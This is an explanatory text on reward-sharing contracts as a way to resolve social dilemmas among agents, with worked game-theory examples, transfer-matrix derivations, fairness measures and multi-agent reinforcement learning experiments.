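Before the game, each of *n* agents commits to keep a proportion *s* of its future reward and to split the rest equally among the other *n* − 1. The agents then play as usual, and the agreement doesn't require anyone to take any particular action. Afterwards they hand over what they owe, and they share losses in the same way as gains. Agent *i* ends up with

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j .$$

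Suppose the two villagers each agree to keep 60 per cent of their wood and give the other 40 per cent to their neighbour. Logging freely still brings in one more unit of wood than holding back, but the villager now keeps only 0.6 of it. The neighbour also loses three units, of which the villager would have received 40 per cent, or 1.2 units. A villager who logs freely therefore ends up 0.6 units worse off than by holding back.

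The table shows how much wood each villager has after the exchange, with the first villager's amount listed first.

| | Keep 100% | Keep 75% | Keep 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| First holds back, second logs | 0, 4 | 1, 3 | 1.6, 2.4 |
| First logs, second holds back | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | 2.4, 1.6 |
| Both log | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A villager who keeps 75 per cent of their own reward is indifferent between logging and holding back, since both give 3 if the neighbour holds back and 1 if the neighbour logs. At 60 per cent, holding back is better whatever the neighbour does. It gives 3 instead of 2.4 if the neighbour holds back, and 1.6 instead of 1 if the neighbour logs.

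When both villagers hold back, each gives the other 1.2 units, so the transfers cancel out. The villagers are still two units richer than they would have been without the agreement, because it changed what they did. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* that giving reward away can therefore bring the giver a net profit.

This can happen even if only one villager gives. Suppose one pledges 40 per cent of their wood and the neighbour pledges nothing. If the neighbour holds back, they lose one unit but raise the giver's harvest by three and receive 1.2 of those units, so they hold back. The giver receives none of the neighbour's wood, so they log freely. The giver harvests 4 units, hands over 1.6 and keeps 2.4, compared with 1 if neither had pledged.

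### How much each agent can keep

When an agent cooperates, its own reward falls by *c*, of which it bears only *sc*. The others' rewards rise by *b* between them, and the agent receives a fraction (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) of that. Cooperation therefore pays when

$$\frac{1-s}{n-1}\,b > s\,c .$$

Solving for *s* gives the self-interest level, the largest proportion that agents can keep:

$$s^* = \frac{b}{b+c(n-1)} .$$

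At exactly *s*\* the agents are indifferent, so they must keep slightly less to have a reason to help. In the forest, *b* is 3, *c* is 1 and *n* is 2, so *s*\* is 3/4.

The formula is the threshold for *w* in another form. Dividing an agent's reward after the exchange by *s* doesn't change which action is best for it, and leaves its own reward plus the others' total multiplied by

$$w = \frac{1-s}{s(n-1)} .$$

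Setting this equal to *c*/*b* gives *s*\* again. A villager who keeps 60 per cent behaves like one who keeps everything but gives the neighbour's wood a weight of 2/3.

In Chicken and Stag Hunt, *c* is 1 and *b* is only 2 when cooperating is costly, so *s*\* is 2/3.

In the public goods game with multiplier *m*, the formula simplifies to

$$s^* = \frac{m}{n} .$$

Everyone receives the same amount from the pot, so sharing that money changes nothing. A contributed unit still returns *m*/*n* to each player, including the giver. But a player who keeps the unit must now share it and is left with *s*, so contributing is better when *s* is below *m*/*n*.

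Players who share too little reward to bring about full cooperation can still cooperate in part. Willis and colleagues give a version of the game in which the multiplier is lower for contributions above a certain amount. Suppose the organiser doubles the first half-unit that each of three players contributes and multiplies the rest by 1.5. If players keep 60 per cent of their reward, they will contribute only when each unit returns more than 0.6 to them. They will therefore contribute the first half-unit, which returns 0.67 per unit, but not the second, which returns 0.5 per unit.

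Willis and colleagues interpret Chen and Kempe's model of altruism as a common fund. Each agent contributes a proportion of its reward, and the fund is divided equally among all the agents. Unlike in reward exchange, each agent gets back some of what it contributes. In a two-player game, an agent that contributes half its reward gets half of that contribution back, so it keeps three-quarters of its reward. This is why the forest's threshold is 1/2 on Chen and Kempe's scale but 3/4 as a self-interest level.

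### Why large groups must share more

If each agent keeps 1/*n* of its reward and receives 1/*n* of everyone else's, all agents end up with the same amount. An agent can then increase its own reward only by increasing the group's total. In a social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it, cooperating always increases that total, so equal division resolves every such dilemma and *s*\* is never below 1/*n*.

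How close *s*\* comes to this lower bound depends on how the benefit of cooperation spreads. The table compares three cases. In the first, a player gives up 1 unit so that the others receive 3 units in total. The second is the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. In the third, which resembles the lighthouse, a player gives up 1 unit and every other player receives 3.

| Players | Lower bound 1/*n* | 3 units divided among the others | Public goods | 3 units to each other player |
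|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 15% | 75% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 75% |

In the first case, the threshold for *w* is 1/3 at every group size, yet agents in a group of 100 must give away 97 per cent of their reward. Each agent splits what it gives among 99 others, so nobody owns more than about 1 per cent of anyone else's reward. For that share to influence an agent's decisions, the agent must keep less than three times as much, or about 3 per cent, of its own reward. In the lighthouse case, an agent's stake in each other agent's reward also shrinks as the group grows, but a cooperative act increases proportionately more of those rewards.

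An agent that keeps only 3 per cent of its reward has little reason to work hard when nobody can check its effort. If each agent's actions mainly affect a few others, the group can reduce this problem by sharing unequally, so that each agent keeps more of its own reward.

### Playing a fixed number of times

Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't change *s*\*. Suppose two villagers each keep 80 per cent of their own reward and log the same forest for ten seasons. In the tenth season, holding back can't secure any future cooperation, so both log freely. Both know this in the ninth season, so they have no reason to hold back then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season. The villagers will cooperate only if they share enough to make holding back worthwhile within a single season, which means each keeping less than 75 per cent.

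If the players don't know when the game will end, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation without any sharing. But Willis and colleagues note that this adds good equilibria without removing the bad ones, so players may still defect. The backward reasoning also works only if players carry it through to the first round, which Gemini 3 Pro evidently didn't do in Affonso's ten-round game.

### What sharing adds to concern

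An agent that shares its reward has the same incentives as one with the corresponding *w*, but different material results. A caring villager who holds back while the neighbour logs freely ends up with no wood. If each villager keeps 60 per cent of their wood and gives the rest to the other, the one who holds back gets 1.6 units. Sharing moves wood between the villagers without adding any, so the total in that case is 4 units either way.

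Willis and colleagues object that methods based on intrinsic rewards often leave the source of the extra reward unexplained, and that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt such a method. Reward exchange doesn't require altruism, because it can get selfish agents more of the reward they already want.

Sharing can also survive the kind of selection that eliminated carers in the selfish village. Suppose a contract binds every villager to keep 60 per cent, and a fraction *q* of them hold back while the rest log. Those who hold back now average 1.6 + 1.4*q* units of wood, and those who log average 1 + 1.4*q*. If villagers copy strategies that earn more on average, holding back spreads.

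Under the contract, the logger in a mixed pair still ends up with more than the other villager, 2.4 units to 1.6, so a villager who cares only about having more than the neighbour would log. The two end up with the same amount only if they divide everything equally.

Sharing creates the same incentives as concern for others, so it has some of the same problems. The ten households that stayed at the expensive facility when *w* was 1/2 would be stuck there too if they shared their costs so that each kept 18 per cent of its own, which corresponds to the same weight.

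### A currency that everyone values

Reward exchange requires something that agents can transfer and that they all value equally. Money often comes close to meeting these conditions. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange a share of their profits. Each country would then gain less from overfishing and benefit from healthier stocks in the others' waters. The researchers argue that quotas often fail because they leave the incentive to overfish in place.

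Other rewards lose value when they change hands. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, give the example of an object its owner is emotionally attached to. Suppose the neighbour's wood is worth only half as much to each villager as their own. For sharing to make them cooperate, they must then keep less than 60 per cent instead of 75. Each ends up with the equivalent of about 2.4 units, which is still better than the 1 unit each would get if both logged freely and shared nothing. If the neighbour's wood is worth only a tenth as much, they must keep less than 23 per cent, and each ends up with about 0.92 units. Sharing would still make them cooperate, but they would be worse off than if they had not shared at all.

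### Making the commitment binding

Once the harvest is in, a selfish villager would rather keep all of it. If the neighbour expects this, the promised share gives them no reason to hold back. The villagers therefore need a way to enforce the agreement.

People and companies can use legal contracts and go to court if someone refuses to pay. Willis and colleagues also mention smart contracts, which are programs, usually on a blockchain, that pay automatically when certain conditions are met. A smart contract can divide only the income that passes through it.

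Smart contracts also create new ways to manipulate agreements. Sun et al. (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn about "maximal extractable value", the profit people can make when processing blockchain transactions by reordering, adding or leaving out transactions. They estimate that between several million and billions of dollars are at stake, enough to motivate serious attacks on commitments between artificial agents.

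Artificial agents may also be able to make sharing conditional through a program game, in which each player submits a program that acts for it and can read or simulate the other programs before acting. A program could share its player's reward only if the other program will do the same. Neither player then has to trust a promise, but each must be sure that the code its program reads is the code that will run. Agents may also have private information that affects whether an agreement is worthwhile. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, extend program games to let agents reveal such information on condition that others do too. They describe cases where conditional disclosure makes full cooperation possible but unconditional disclosure doesn't.

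Reputation may be enough to make people keep their promises when no outside party can enforce them. Krellner and Han (2023), in *Words are not Wind*, model joint commitments, in which neither person promises anything unless the other does. In their model, how people behave in a dilemma affects their reputation only if they have made such a commitment. People who keep their word gain trust, and others can choose to make commitments only with them. Krellner and Han show that this can prevent free-riding even when the same two people never meet again.

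Agents may cooperate less when their agreements are weakly enforced. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) tested this with three learning agents that could discard their chips or give them to each other. Two agents that helped each other could split the win and leave the third with nothing. Agents learned to form such alliances when breaking a contract was punished, but they gave fewer chips than when contracts were fully binding. According to the paper, this was probably because agents sometimes broke the contracts, so some fear and greed remained. These contracts governed actions, but a promise to share reward would have the same problem if agents could break it.

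### Whether selfish agents would sign

Suppose the villagers' contract takes effect only if both sign. If the neighbour signs, a villager gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If the neighbour refuses, the villager gets 1 either way. Signing is never worse than refusing, but a villager who expects the neighbour to refuse gains nothing by signing. Tewolde and colleagues note the same weakness in contracts that specify payments for particular actions, where everyone rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium.

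Separate pledges avoid this problem in the forest. If each villager can pledge 40 per cent of their wood regardless of what the other does, pledging gives a villager 2.4 units instead of 1 when the neighbour doesn't pledge, and 3 instead of 1.6 when the neighbour does. However, a villager whose neighbour has pledged 40 per cent does better still by pledging just over 20 per cent, which is enough to keep both of them cooperating and leaves that villager with almost 3.6 units. A contract that sets the same proportion for both prevents this.

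Tewolde and colleagues told six language models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. The models proposed payment contracts, voted on them and decided whether to accept the winner, which they usually did. They averaged 7 without any mechanism and 80 with contracts, on a scale where universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 100. Those contracts attached payments to actions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about sharing reward. Contracts may also be too complicated for weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still had trouble cooperating in Stag Hunt when contracts were available.

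Equal sharing can be a bad deal for an agent that starts richer. Suppose one villager has an extra 10 units of wood whatever happens. The value of *s*\* is still 3/4, because the extra wood doesn't depend on anyone's actions. Without a contract, both log freely and the richer villager has 11 units. If both keep 60 per cent and hold back, the richer villager ends up with 9 and the poorer one with 7. Even if they keep almost 75 per cent, the richer villager gets only about 10.5 and should refuse the contract. Leaving the extra 10 units out of the agreement would solve the problem.

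An agent may also refuse because it expects others to cooperate anyway. In Chicken, a driver who is sure the other will swerve can drive on and get 4. Signing a contract that makes both swerve would reduce this to 3. If the driver thinks the other will swerve with probability *p*, driving on gives 4*p* on average, which is more than 3 when *p* is above three-quarters. Willis and colleagues conclude that in partial social dilemmas such agreements can't be rational for every belief a player might hold. If both drivers are confident enough to refuse, they crash and get 0.

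Logging is dominant in the forest, so a rational villager wouldn't normally expect a selfish neighbour to hold back. But if the neighbour is known to care enough to hold back even without a contract, a selfish villager gets 4 without a contract and 3 with one. Visible concern for others can therefore remove a selfish partner's reason to share reward.

### Staying out of a group's agreement

With more than two players, an agent may hope that the others will agree to share reward without it. In a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 2, if all three share enough reward to make contributing worthwhile, each ends up with 2. If only two share with each other, both still contribute and everyone gets 4/3 from the pot, but the outsider also keeps its own unit and ends up with 2.33. Each player would therefore rather be the one who stays out, even though the group then gets 5 in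 total instead of 6.

A clause that cancels the contract unless all three sign would remove this temptation, because a player who refused would then get only 1. But the threat to cancel may not be credible. If one player did refuse, the other two could get 4/3 each instead of 1 by making a new contract between themselves.

Economists have studied this problem as a limit on the Coase theorem, the idea that people who can bargain and enforce agreements without cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997) argue in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that an agreement is truly voluntary only if people first decide separately whether to take part in the bargaining. In their public goods model, outcomes can range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs can undermine the efficient equilibrium. Paltseva and Ellingsen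 found in *Confining the Coase Theorem* that two players always reach an efficient outcome in the equilibria the paper considers. With more players and voluntary participation, there are situations where all such equilibria are inefficient, because some players stay out to benefit from the others' agreement.

Hong and Lim (2016) ran Dixit and Olson's game as an experiment. Groups fell short of full efficiency, but by somewhat less than the model predicted, particularly with more players.

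## Choosing who shares with whom, and how much

Under equal exchange, each agent splits the reward it gives up among all the others, including those whose actions barely affect it. A villager whose harvest depends on one neighbour gains no protection by giving wood to the rest of the village. Willis and colleagues therefore also studied contracts in which each agent can give a different proportion of its reward to each of the others.

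### The transfer matrix

A table of proportions called the reward transfer matrix describes such a contract. The entry *t*ᵢⱼ is the proportion of agent *i*'s reward that it gives to agent *j*, and *t*ᵢᵢ is the proportion it keeps. Every entry lies between 0 and 1 and every row adds up to 1, so agents can neither promise more than they earn nor destroy any of it. After the transfers, agent *i* has

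$$r_i' = \sum_j t_{ji}\, r_j .$$

Row *i* of the matrix shows where agent *i*'s reward goes, and column *i* shows the share agent *i* owns of each agent's reward, including its own. Equal exchange is the special case where every diagonal entry is *s* and every other entry is (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

The general self-interest level, *g*\*, is the largest proportion of its own reward that every agent can keep while cooperation stays dominant. If some agents keep more than others, *g*\* is the proportion kept by the agent who keeps least. It is never lower than *s*\*, since equal exchange is one of the contracts the agents could choose. As with *s*\*, agents must keep slightly less than *g*\* to have a reason to cooperate.

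A computer can find *g*\* by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints when everything is a weighted sum of the unknowns. The program maximises a number *z* subject to

$$t_{ii}\ge z,\qquad 0\le t_{ij}\le 1,\qquad \sum_j t_{ij}=1,$$

$$\sum_j t_{ji}\,\bigl[r_j(C,a_{-i})-r_j(D,a_{-i})\bigr]\ \ge\ 0 .$$

In the last line, *C* and *D* are agent *i*'s two actions, and *a*₋ᵢ is a combination of choices by everyone else. The line requires that agent *i* not gain by defecting once it counts its stakes in other agents' rewards. This must hold for every agent and for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the others' choices, so there are 12 conditions for three agents.

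### Three villagers

Two versions of the forest with three villagers show when unequal sharing helps. In both, a villager who holds back loses 1 unit of wood, and the others gain 3 units in total. In the spread version, each of the others gains 1.5 units. In the one-neighbour version, a single villager gains all 3 units. Villager 1's restraint benefits villager 2, villager 2's benefits villager 3, and villager 3's benefits villager 1.

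Under equal exchange, villagers can keep 3/5 of their wood in either version. But in the one-neighbour version, half of what they give goes to somebody who has no effect on their harvest. Suppose each villager instead keeps 3/4 and gives 1/4 to the person whose restraint benefits them. If villager 1 logs freely, they keep 3/4 of the extra unit. Villager 2 loses 3 units, of which villager 1 would have received a quarter, or 3/4 of a unit. Villager 1 is therefore indifferent, and *g*\* is 3/4. The best matrices for the spread version (left) and the one-neighbour version (right) are as follows, with the fraction in front multiplying every entry:

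$$\frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 3 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1\\ 1 & 3 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

No contract does better than 3/5 in the spread version. A villager who keeps a proportion *k* of their own wood loses *k* by holding back and gains 1.5 times the total of their stakes in the other two harvests, so those stakes must add up to at least two-thirds of *k*. Every stake a villager owns was given away by another, so on average villagers must give away at least two-thirds as much as they keep, and can therefore keep at most 3/5.

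### Larger networks

The same reasoning extends to bigger groups. If everyone is in the same position, let *h* be what one cooperative act gives to whoever benefits from it most. Agents do best to share only with those who help them most, and then

$$g^* = \frac{h}{h+c}.$$

This formula reproduces the results that Willis and colleagues derived for three networks of players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table below uses the numbers from the forest example (a cost of 1 and a total benefit of 3) and adds a fourth network in which one player is a hub.

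| Who benefits from an act | *s*\*, 10 players | *g*\*, 10 players | *s*\*, 100 players | *g*\*, 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | 25% | 75% | 2.9% | 75% |
| Everyone, but less with distance | 25% | 44% | 2.9% | 43% |
| Everyone equally | 25% | 25% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| One hub and its partners | 25% | 25% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

When an act benefits one neighbour, *h* is 3 however many players there are.

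In the distance-weighted network, players sit in a circle and each extra step between them halves their effect on each other. In a large circle, a player's two immediate neighbours each get a quarter of the benefit, so *h* is 3/4. Players need to share only with these two neighbours. They also benefit when players further away cooperate, but those players already have a reason to cooperate because their own neighbours share with them.

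When everyone benefits equally, *h* is 3/(*n* − 1), which shrinks as the group grows. In this case unequal sharing can't raise the amount that players keep, but it can reduce the number of transfers. Ten players who share equally make 90 transfers. They would make only 10 if each gave its whole 75 per cent to one other player and everybody received from exactly one.

The formulas also hold for Chicken and Stag Hunt. In both games the benefit is 2 when cooperating is costly, so players can keep 67 per cent of their reward in the one-neighbour network and 33 per cent in a very large distance-weighted network.

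In the hub network, one player plays a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others, using the same action in every game, and the others don't affect each other. When the hub cooperates, it loses 1 per partner and each partner gains 3. A partner cooperates only if its share of the hub's reward is at least a third of the proportion it keeps of its own. With nine partners, a hub that keeps 25 per cent can give each of them 8.3 per cent, which is just enough if they also keep 25 per cent. With 99 partners, the same hub can give each only about 0.76 per cent. In a 2025 summary of these results, Willis and colleagues conclude that as the group grows, *g*\* stays stable if agents mainly affect a neighbourhood, but tends to zero if each agent's number of connections grows too. They also conclude that the most connected agent may limit *g*\*.

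The hub's partners have the opposite problem. Each keeps 25 per cent of its reward and needs to give the hub only 8.3 per cent. It can't keep the remaining two-thirds, because it would then gain by defecting, but no particular agent needs to receive it. Willis and colleagues call this remainder excess reward. If it all goes to the hub, universal cooperation leaves the hub with 27 and each partner with 3. If the partners divide it among themselves, the hub gets 9 and each partner gets 5. The value of *g*\* is the same in both cases.

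Economists have studied similar networks in which people trade effort instead of reward. Elliott and Golub (2021), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, measure how much of their own effort each agent would give for a unit of every other agent's effort. They then imagine a market in which agents buy each other's effort at personal prices, with each paying in proportion to the marginal benefit it receives. In the resulting outcome, each agent's effort equals the sum of the others' efforts, weighted by how much it values them:

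$$a_i = \sum_{j} B_{ij}\, a_j .$$

No subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving and making its own deal. But trading effort works only if favours eventually come back to whoever gives them. In Elliott and Golub's four-agent example, the agent that helps least is the only one the others can't do without, because every loop of favours passes through it.

Sharing reward can work even when the sharing doesn't form a loop. Suppose three villages lie along a river, and treating sewage costs a village 1 and saves the next village downstream 3. Treatment only helps downstream, so the lower villages can't return the top village's favour. But if each of the lower two pledges two-thirds of its own reward to the village above it, the upper two both gain by treating their sewage. Compared with an untreated river, the top village then gains 1/3, the middle one 2 2/3, and the lowest 1.

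### Games without a pattern

Willis and colleagues also solved a three-player game whose payoffs follow no pattern. The players can keep 36.4 per cent under equal exchange and 48.7 per cent under the best unequal contract.

Under equal exchange, a single case limits how much of their rewards the players can keep. When player 2 cooperates and player 3 defects, player 1 can gain 7 by defecting, which reduces the others' rewards by 4 each. To remove that temptation, all three players must keep no more than 4/11 (about 36 per cent) of their rewards, although player 2 would still cooperate if everyone kept 54 per cent, and player 3 if everyone kept 44 per cent. In the unequal contract, players 2 and 3 each give 43 per cent of their reward to player 1, who gives 21 per cent to player 2 and 30 per cent to player 3.

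Player 3 might refuse to sign the contract because it lowers player 3's reward. Without a contract, players 1 and 3 defect in the only equilibrium where nobody randomises, and the three players receive 8, 2 and 8. With the contract, they receive 9.9, 5.4 and 6.7, which raises the total from 18 to 22. No other contract that reaches *g*\* gives player 3 more than 7.2, which is still less than the 8 player 3 receives without one.

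Markets with personal prices can have the same defect. *When Do Markets Work?* (2026) proves that charging each consumer a personal price for other people's effects on them leads to an efficient outcome, but not necessarily one that everybody prefers to an ordinary market. In one of its two-consumer examples, one consumer gains and the other loses.

In the irregular game, a small concession is enough to fix this. If the players need to keep only 46 per cent, a contract can give them about 9.4, 4.5 and 8.04, so all three do better than they would without one. A designer could find such contracts by adding a minimum final reward for each player to the same linear program.

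Finding the best contract takes much longer as the number of players grows. Willis and colleagues timed their program on a game in which player 2 starts with twice player 1's claim on the total reward, player 3 with three times, and so on. Defecting doubles a player's claim. With 8 players, the program took 0.02 seconds on a laptop, and with 17 it took about 86 seconds. Each extra player multiplied the time by about 2.5 on average. At that rate, a game with 30 players would take about half a year, and its payoff table would contain about 30 billion numbers. Willis and colleagues used only equal exchange for Commons Harvest, where nobody can write down the payoffs.

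One suggestion is that the best contracts may generally need few transfers. The one-neighbour and distance-weighted networks support this, but the game with unequal claims fits less well. Its only optimal contract for five players uses 14 of the 20 possible transfers, with each player keeping 47.1 per cent of their own reward.

### When one agent should defect

In Too Many Cooks in Prison, the tax game described earlier, the total reward is highest when exactly two of the three citizens pay. The table shows what a citizen gets before any sharing and after equal exchange in which everyone keeps 60 per cent.

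| Others who pay | Paying | Evading | Paying, after exchange | Evading, after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

After the exchange, all three outcomes with a single evader are Nash equilibria, so the game counts as solved by Apt and Schäfer's standard. But the citizens still have to settle who evades, and each would prefer to do so because the evader gets 3 while the payers get 2 each. If they can't communicate, they could end up in another equilibrium, in which each independently evades half the time. Exactly one citizen then evades in only three cases out of eight, and the total averages 5.25 instead of 7.

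A public lottery could solve this, but equal exchange can't because it leaves the citizens in identical positions. If the citizens draw lots to choose the evader and everyone keeps 60 per cent, nobody gains by departing from the result, and each citizen has the same chance of the larger reward.

Without a lottery, the citizens can agree in advance that citizen 1 will evade, and write a contract that makes this the dominant outcome. The best such contract is

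$$\begin{pmatrix} 3/11 & 4/11 & 4/11\\ 0 & 3/11 & 8/11\\ 0 & 8/11 & 3/11\end{pmatrix},$$

so *g*\* is 3/11, or 27 per cent. Citizen 1 receives nothing from the others and never does better by paying. Citizens 2 and 3 exchange most of their rewards, which gives each a reason not to join in the evasion. Citizen 1 ends up with only 1.09, while the other two get 2.95 each.

The citizens have to give away so much because dominance requires paying to be best for citizens 2 and 3 even if citizen 1 unexpectedly pays. In that case, citizen 2 would gain 2 by evading, and the others would lose only 0.5 each. If citizens 2 and 3 can rely on citizen 1 to evade, the contract only has to make paying best for them when citizen 1 evades. Citizen 2 would then gain just 1 by evading, and the others would lose 1.5 each, so everyone could keep 9/13, or 69 per cent. Citizen 1 would get 2.77 and the others 2.12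 each.

### Who gets the surplus

A contract that lets agents keep as much as possible can still divide the gains from cooperation in a way some of them think is unfair. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player earns three times as much as the other. In the forest example, that player would be a villager whose wood is worth three times as much as another's.

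| | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour logs freely |
|---|---|---|
| **Richer villager holds back** | 9, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Richer villager logs freely** | 12, 0 | 3, 1 |

(In the original, the 12 is very slightly lower, so that holding back always increases the total.)

When the richer villager logs, they gain 3 and the neighbour loses 3. To hold back, the richer villager must therefore own at least as large a proportion of the neighbour's wood as of their own. The largest proportion of their own wood that both can keep is half, so *g*\* is 1/2. When the neighbour logs, they gain only 1 and the richer villager loses 9, so a stake of 1/18 in the richer villager's wood is enough to stop the neighbour from logging. That leaves 8/18 of the richer villager's wood, or 4 units when both hold back, as excess reward. The richer villager would have a reason to log again if they kept it. If the neighbour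 gets it, both end up with 6.

Equal rewards are one idea of fairness, but the richer villager could object that mutual restraint would have given them 9 units without any transfers. They might instead offer to give the neighbour a quarter of their wood and log freely. The neighbour would still hold back, because holding back would bring in 3 units instead of 1.75. The richer villager would get almost 9, and the total would hardly fall.

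Willis and colleagues suggest judging such divisions by the Shapley value, which bases each person's share on what they add to a group. Shapley (1967) explains it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* by imagining that players join a group one at a time in random order. Each newcomer gets the amount they add to what the group can be sure of earning, and a player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all orders. Alone, the richer villager can be sure of 3 and the neighbour of 1, and together they can earn 12. The richer villager adds 3 when joining first and 11 when joining second, an average of 7. The neighbour adds 1 or 9, an average of 5.

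One of Shapley's examples is a landlord who owns a cornfield and the peasants who work it. If each peasant adds the same amount to the crop, the landlord gets half. The hub is in a similar position, since its partners can gain nothing from each other without it. In the hub network with ten players, the Shapley value gives the hub 24.3 and each partner 3.3. The players can reach this division without lowering *g*\* by giving the hub most of the excess reward.

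Other methods also give the richer villager 7 and the neighbour 5. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that several classic solutions for two-player games coincide when players can pay each other. Their method splits the game into a shared effort to maximise the total and a contest in which each player tries to get ahead. Each villager first gets half of the best total, or 6. In the contest both would log, which puts the richer villager 2 ahead, so the neighbour gives the richer villager half of that lead, or 1.

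The answers can differ when carrying out a threat would also hurt the player making it. Suppose the neighbour could also burn down the forest, leaving both with nothing. The richer villager could no longer be sure of earning anything alone, so the original Shapley value would give them 5.5 and the neighbour 6.5. But if the neighbour burned the forest, they would also lose the unit they could have earned by logging. Kalai and Kalai's method takes this loss into account and gives them 6 each. Shapley recommended a modification by the economist John Harsanyi for such games, and Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) also prefer it. In Harsanyi's version, the division reflects how much each player can threaten the others. A division based on threats predicts how bargaining might end, which isn't necessarily how it should.

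The corrected measure in *Fairness over Equality* compares each agent's reward with its own range, which leads to yet another division. With mutual restraint and no transfers, the richer villager gets 9 out of a possible 12 and the neighbour gets 3 out of a possible 4. Both are three-quarters of the way up their own range, so 9 and 3 is already fair by this measure.

The villagers can make cooperation dominant under any of these divisions by giving each a fixed share of their combined harvest, since each then gains only when the total rises. But the poorer villager keeps less of their own wood as the division becomes less equal.

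| Division | Richer villager | Neighbour | Least that either keeps of their own wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Shapley value | 7 | 5 | 42% |
| Same position in own range | 9 | 3 | 25% |

To avoid this loss, Willis and colleagues propose a neutral party, called the lawyer, who collects the excess reward and distributes it by a rule agreed in advance, but only to players who cooperated. The richer villager can then get some of their own wood back without gaining a reason to log. In this game, the transfers that secure cooperation leave the villagers with 6 and 2, and the lawyer with 4 units to hand out. If the aim is for the richer villager to have twice as much as the neighbour, the lawyer gives them 2 each and they end up with 8 and 4. Giving 1 to the richer villager and 3 to the neighbour would produce the Shapley value, and the reverse would produce the division by range.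 Both villagers keep half of their own wood in every case.

The lawyer has to know who cooperated, whereas ordinary reward sharing requires only a record of what everyone earned. If villagers can hide their logging, the lawyer might return wood to someone who logged freely, which would restore the temptation the contract was meant to remove.

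## Learning agents that share reward

The villagers can work out *s*\* because each has two actions with known payoffs. An agent in a Markov game may make thousands of small decisions about where to walk and which apple to eat, and it can be greedy or restrained to any degree. No table lists the cost *c* and benefit *b* of its cooperation. Researchers therefore estimate *s*\* by training agents that keep different proportions of their own reward and looking for the largest proportion at which the group still does well.

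Willis and colleagues compare each group with one trained on a team reward, where every agent receives an equal share of everything the group earns (*s* = 1/*n*). They estimate *s*\* as the largest *s* at which agents that each maximise their own post-exchange reward earn about as much in total as the team-reward group.

### Three games

The three games come from Melting Pot, a suite of test environments for groups of learning agents. Each episode lasts 2,000 steps.

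- **Commons Harvest.** This is the six-patch orchard described earlier, with seven agents. Each apple is worth 1, and a patch with a single apple left will recover completely in time.
- **Cleanup.** Seven agents play the pollution-clearing game. Apples stop growing when pollution reaches 40 per cent, and at least two agents must clean at the same time to bring the level down.
- **Externality Mushrooms.** Five agents eat mushrooms of four colours. A red one gives 1 to whoever eats it. A green one gives 2, divided equally among all five agents. A blue one gives 3, divided among the four who did not eat it. An orange one destroys red ones, so agents can use it as a punishment. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

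*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives an idea of how much cooperation can raise rewards in a two-agent version of Harvest. Agents that left each other alone and sometimes waited for apples to grow back averaged about 0.3 points each per step, compared with about 0.06 for agents that stunned each other and stripped the orchard.

### From selfish agents to sharing ones

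Agents trained from scratch might learn to cooperate by chance. Willis and colleagues wanted evidence that sharing reward leads agents to cooperate whatever their initial behavior, so they started with agents that had already learned to be selfish.

The researchers first trained one agent alone and then added players one at a time, with every agent keeping all of its own reward. This let the agents learn how the game worked before they had to play with many others. The researchers then introduced reward exchange and lowered *s* in nine steps, chosen so that *w* rose from 0.05 to 1. At every stage, the agents kept what they had learned in the previous stage and trained for 9,000 episodes, or 18 million steps. They learned using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. Each agent had its own neural network, so different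 agents could take on different roles.

The researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds, which set the chance events in training. They found the value of *s* with the highest average total reward, then used Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with one reference, to see which other values did significantly worse. Their estimate of *s*\* is the largest value that did not do significantly worse. They counted a gap as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10 per cent of the time.

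### How much the agents had to share

In Commons Harvest with five or more agents, the selfish stage ended in the collapse described earlier. Taking more apples raised an agent's reward at first, but the others learned to do the same, and soon the agents were stripping the orchard early in every episode.

Sharing reward reversed this. The table shows the group's average total reward at the end of each stage near the threshold, with the standard deviation across the five runs.

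| Proportion kept (*s*) | Weight on others (*w*) | Commons Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 ± 231 | |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | | 4,313 ± 504 |

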